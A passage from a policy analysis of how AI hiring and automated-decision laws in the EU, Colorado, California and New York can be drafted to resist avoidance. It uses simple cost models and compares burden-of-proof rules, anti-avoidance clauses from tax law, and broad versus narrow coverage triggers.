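Organisations can try to avoid an override for profiling by presenting an evaluation as mere classification. The override also has a drawback, which is that it covers harmless predictions. For example, recruitment software might predict which applicants are likely to forget an interview and send them a reminder. That seems to meet the definition of profiling, since it predicts behaviour from personal data, but a mistake would usually mean only an unnecessary text message.

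**Linked components.** The Commission proposes that authorities assess connected modules as one system. In the cost model, an organisation would then no longer avoid the cost of the duties by splitting its product.

Colorado counts a company as a developer if it makes a component intended for a covered system, but not if someone integrates the component without the company's "actual knowledge". This exception is fair to a company whose date-recognition software ends up in a hiring tool, but it also gives suppliers a reason not to ask customers what they are building. A test of what the supplier knew or should have known would reduce that incentive, but suppliers would then have to ask about many harmless uses.

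### Records, proof and anti-avoidance clauses

**Public exemptions.** *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that providers that use the AI Act's Article 6(3) filter must still register their systems, because both Parliament and the Council wanted to keep that duty. In the cost model, a public record raises the chance of being caught. It at least gives anyone looking for false exemptions a list to start from, which New York's researchers did not have.

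The list would help most if authorities checked entries at random. Suppose that an authority checks 5% of exempted systems each year and recognises every false exemption. Over three years, the chance of catching a particular vendor is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The mid-sized vendor described earlier, which faced a maximum fine of 3 million euros, would gain from misclassifying its software only if that chance was below about 11.8%. Checking one system in 20 could therefore be enough if authorities imposed the maximum fine. But the vendor could respond by claiming that its product has no listed use, and so avoid registering. To prevent this, a law could also require registration from vendors whose products come close to a listed use, though this would mean more paperwork for companies that rightly fall outside the rules.

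A law can put the **burden of proof** on whoever claims an exemption, which makes an investigation more likely to end in a penalty. Suppose an authority investigates 10% of employers a year. If it has to prove that a review was a sham, and succeeds in a quarter of cases, an employer that uses nominal sign-off has a 2.5% chance of a penalty. If the employer has to prove that the review was real, and fails nine times out of ten, the chance is 9%. Nominal sign-off was worthwhile for the employer only if the chance of a penalty was below 5.8%, so the second rule would deter it and the first would not, with the same number of investigations.

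Requiring proof of review burdens employers who review applications carefully but keep poor records. If recruiters spend an extra 30 seconds per file on notes, that would add about 33,000 euros, or about 5%, to the cost of reviewing 100,000 applications. That seems reasonable for a large employer. But a shop owner who read eight applications might have nothing to show an investigator, so a small-business exception or a lower standard of proof would make sense.

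Employers could also fabricate evidence of human review. Software that ranks applicants can easily write a different, plausible reason for each rejection, which the recruiter only has to paste in. An authority should therefore give more weight to evidence that is hard to fabricate afterwards, such as decisions the recruiter recorded before seeing the score, or how often she caught planted errors.

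**A general anti-avoidance clause.** Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule in their tax law that lets the tax authority deny the benefit of an arrangement that complies with the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. A similar clause for automated decisions might let a regulator disregard any arrangement that an organisation made mainly to escape the law's duties and that leaves people facing substantially the same risk.

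The second condition protects an employer that hires real reviewers only to avoid Article 22. An authority could test whether the risk has changed by running a sample of past applications through the old and new processes. If both reject almost exactly the same applicants for the same reasons, the risk probably hasn't changed.

General anti-avoidance rules appear to reduce tax avoidance. Cowx and Kerr (2024), in *The general anti-avoidance rule*, studied how corporate tax avoidance changed when countries introduced or strengthened such rules, and found a statistically and economically significant decrease among both domestic firms and multinationals. The effect was strongest for firms that had avoided the most tax and for firms in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. This suggests that a general anti-avoidance rule may work better when the taxpayer bears that burden, although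 countries that place it on taxpayers may also differ in other ways.

*Building a Better GAAR* (2008) uses economic theory to argue for general anti-avoidance rules. It treats tax avoidance as a negative externality, a cost that one party's conduct imposes on others, and finds no consequences of avoidance that would justify tolerating it. The argument fits hiring well because an employer that avoids an AI law saves money while the applicant bears the risk.

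Weisbach (2002) argues in *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines* that these doctrines make a tax system more efficient by making taxable income respond less to tax. But they can't identify avoidance perfectly, so they also lead taxpayers to change their behaviour in wasteful ways. Under a similar doctrine in an AI law, an employer might make its hiring process needlessly elaborate so that it looks less like avoidance.

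An anti-avoidance clause would probably have less effect on automated decisions than on tax. Companies that avoid tax still file annual returns, so the authority knows who they are and roughly what they earn, but an employer that considers itself outside Article 22 files nothing. Tax authorities can also measure the benefit of an arrangement in money, while there is no agreed unit for measuring an applicant's risk of an unfair rejection. The clause would therefore probably need public exemptions or random inspections to have much effect.

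The anti-avoidance clause would also need a penalty. If it only made the employer comply from then on, as denying a tax benefit only makes a company pay the tax it owed, the employer would lose little by trying to avoid the law.

The most serious objection to general anti-avoidance rules is that they create uncertainty. Prebble and Prebble (2010) examine whether such rules breach the rule of law, which requires that people can find out in advance what the law demands of them. An employer that carefully followed New York's published rule on weights could fairly complain if the city later punished it for doing so. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing examples and giving binding answers to employers that ask before they act. This would cost the regulator money, but an employer that chose not to ask would have less of an excuse.

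### Lighter duties

Legislators can also reduce avoidance by giving organisations less to avoid. If the legal duties in the cost model fall from 300,000 to 50,000 euros a year, nominal sign-off pays only when the chance of a penalty is below

(50,000 − 11,000) ÷ 5,000,000 ≈ 0.8%

If the duties cost less than 11,000 euros, avoidance never pays, because paying someone to click approval costs more than complying. But lighter duties may not discourage avoidance if legislators also cut the penalty. With duties of 50,000 euros and a penalty of 500,000 euros, avoidance pays whenever the chance of being penalised is below 7.8%, a higher threshold than before legislators lightened the duties.

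Colorado's new act removes the earlier requirement to conduct impact assessments, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. An employer must still tell applicants about the software it uses and, within 30 days of rejecting one, describe the software's part in the decision. But the act provides a right to cure violations, and individuals can't sue under it. An employer that expects a chance to correct its mistakes before paying a penalty has less reason to comply early.

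Lighter duties give everyone less protection, including people whose cases no employer would have tried to hide. Telling an applicant that software ranked her does not replace testing that software for bias. Lighter duties make most sense where the heavier ones achieve little or where few organisations would comply with them.

### How much evidence supports each choice

Courts have tested a few of these choices in cases about automated decisions. Support for the rest comes from tax law or from reasoning about incentives.

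| Drafting choice | Test so far | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose instead of human involvement | None; the AI Act's duties for listed systems have yet to begin | Plausible |
| Assistance, with duties scaled to impact | In force in Canada since 2019, with few early assessments and no reported discipline | Broad wording is workable, but compliance is uncertain |
| Influence on the outcome | New York's version since 2023, with very few published audits; Colorado's has yet to begin | Weak when employers set the weights |
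| Criteria for real involvement | Dutch judges applied a similar test to Uber | Good in court, unknown elsewhere |
| Profiling override | None | Plausible |
| Linked components | The SCHUFA judgment connected an agency's score to a bank's refusal | Some support in court |
| Public exemptions | None; New York shows how little outsiders can learn without them | Plausible |
| Burden of proof on the organisation | Important to the result in Uber's appeal; tax studies point the same way | Fairly good |
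| General anti-avoidance clause | Tax law only | Good in tax, plausible here |
| Lighter duties | No measured effect on avoidance | Plausible |

Even the court cases show only that an organisation can lose because of a law's wording if somebody sues it. They don't measure how many other organisations changed their behaviour.

Researchers may soon be able to run a better test by comparing what employers tell applicants in California and Colorado. From January 2027, an employer that hires in both states, and whose recruiters read every file alongside the software's score, will probably owe applicants a notice in Colorado but not in California. The comparison would be imperfect because the states' duties differ as well as their definitions. If an employer tells Colorado applicants that the software plays a large role but claims independent human judgment in California, Californian investigators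 would also have good reason to look more closely.

### The case for and against broad triggers

The best argument for a broad trigger is that software can do great harm without making the final decision. Palmiotto cites the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which led the government to resign in 2021. The system assessed risk but did not decide cases. Thousands of families still fell into debt after false accusations, and more than 1,000 children were taken from their homes. A law limited to decisions without human involvement could easily have failed to cover such a system.

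A broad trigger also fits experimental evidence that reviewers can carry a system's bias into their own decisions, even when they often disagree with it. If careful reviewers still pass on some of the system's mistakes, their involvement is a weak reason to remove every other safeguard.

The first argument against broad definitions is their cost. Suppose a state has 1,000 tools that play some part in decisions about people, and 50 of them are dangerous. A narrow law covers 100 tools, including 30 of the dangerous ones. A broad law covers 650, including all 50. If the duties cost 8,600 dollars per tool, the average from California's estimates, the narrow law costs 860,000 dollars a year and the broad one about 5.6 million. Covering the other 20 dangerous tools therefore costs an extra 4.7 million dollars a year, or about 237,000 dollars for each of them.

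That may be worth paying for software that wrongly accuses families of fraud, but not for software that occasionally recommends the wrong training course. Scaling the duties to each tool's assessed risk could change the result. If the 600 harmless tools each needed only a 500-dollar assessment, the broad law would cost 730,000 dollars, less than the narrow one. But this assumes that the assessment correctly identifies the dangerous tools. If organisations assess their own tools, some that would have avoided the law's definition will instead understate their tools' risk.

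Broad definitions can cover simple tools unintentionally. Colorado's definition starts with technology that uses computation to process personal data and assist a decision. Taken literally, that could include a calculator, so legislators excluded calculators, databases and spell-checkers by name. They also excluded spreadsheets, but only if a person has to analyse them and they use no machine learning. The exclusions spare small businesses some needless paperwork, but vendors could try to avoid the law by giving their products an excluded label, such as "database", which can describe many kinds of software.

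Broad laws also produce notices that few people read. Someone who applies for 50 jobs may see 50 nearly identical statements that the employer uses automated technology. Colorado lets employers give this advance notice through a prominent link, which is easy to provide and easy to ignore. The explanation after a rejection is more likely to be useful, because it reaches people when they have a reason to read it and tells them how to correct their data or ask for a review. Unread notices are therefore a stronger argument against general notices than against broad coverage.

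Legal uncertainty is a harder objection to answer. A small employer that uses a typing test as a minor factor among eight can't easily find out whether the result is "non-de minimis". Colorado's attorney general must write rules on disclosures and applicants' rights but isn't required to define that phrase. The employer can pay a lawyer, treat the test as covered, or stop using it and rely on a manager's impression, which could be worse for applicants. Large companies can spread the cost of legal advice over many thousands of decisions, so an unclear broad law may burden small employers most. Guidance like Canada's can settle common cases, but it takes time to write and must be updated as new products appear.

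Finally, a broad law may not last. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiations over Colorado's 2024 act, during which many in the technology industry warned that it would drive companies away. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the replacement passed with broad bipartisan support. Lobbying was not the only cause, since some objections about cost were reasonable. Still, the 2024 act protected nobody while it was not yet in force.

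When legislators have to compromise, a law with narrower coverage is easier to avoid than one with fewer duties. California's regulator narrowed its trigger from software that "facilitates" decisions to software that replaces them, while Colorado kept a broad trigger and cut the duties. An employer whose recruiters read each file is therefore not covered in California. In Colorado it probably still has to tell applicants about the software, which gives them and the state some chance to notice a problem. If the software proves harmful, Colorado's legislators can add duties for systems the law already covers, whereas California's would first have to reopen the argument about coverage.

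But a broad trigger achieves very little if the duties attached to it are too light. The AI Act originally required every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of its systems, to ensure that its staff had enough AI literacy. In 2026, the European Union decided that this strict duty did not suit everyone and was a particular burden on smaller companies. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, without guaranteeing any specific level. Almost no company has a reason to avoid that duty, but an employer can meet it without changing much about how its recruiters use a ranking of candidates.
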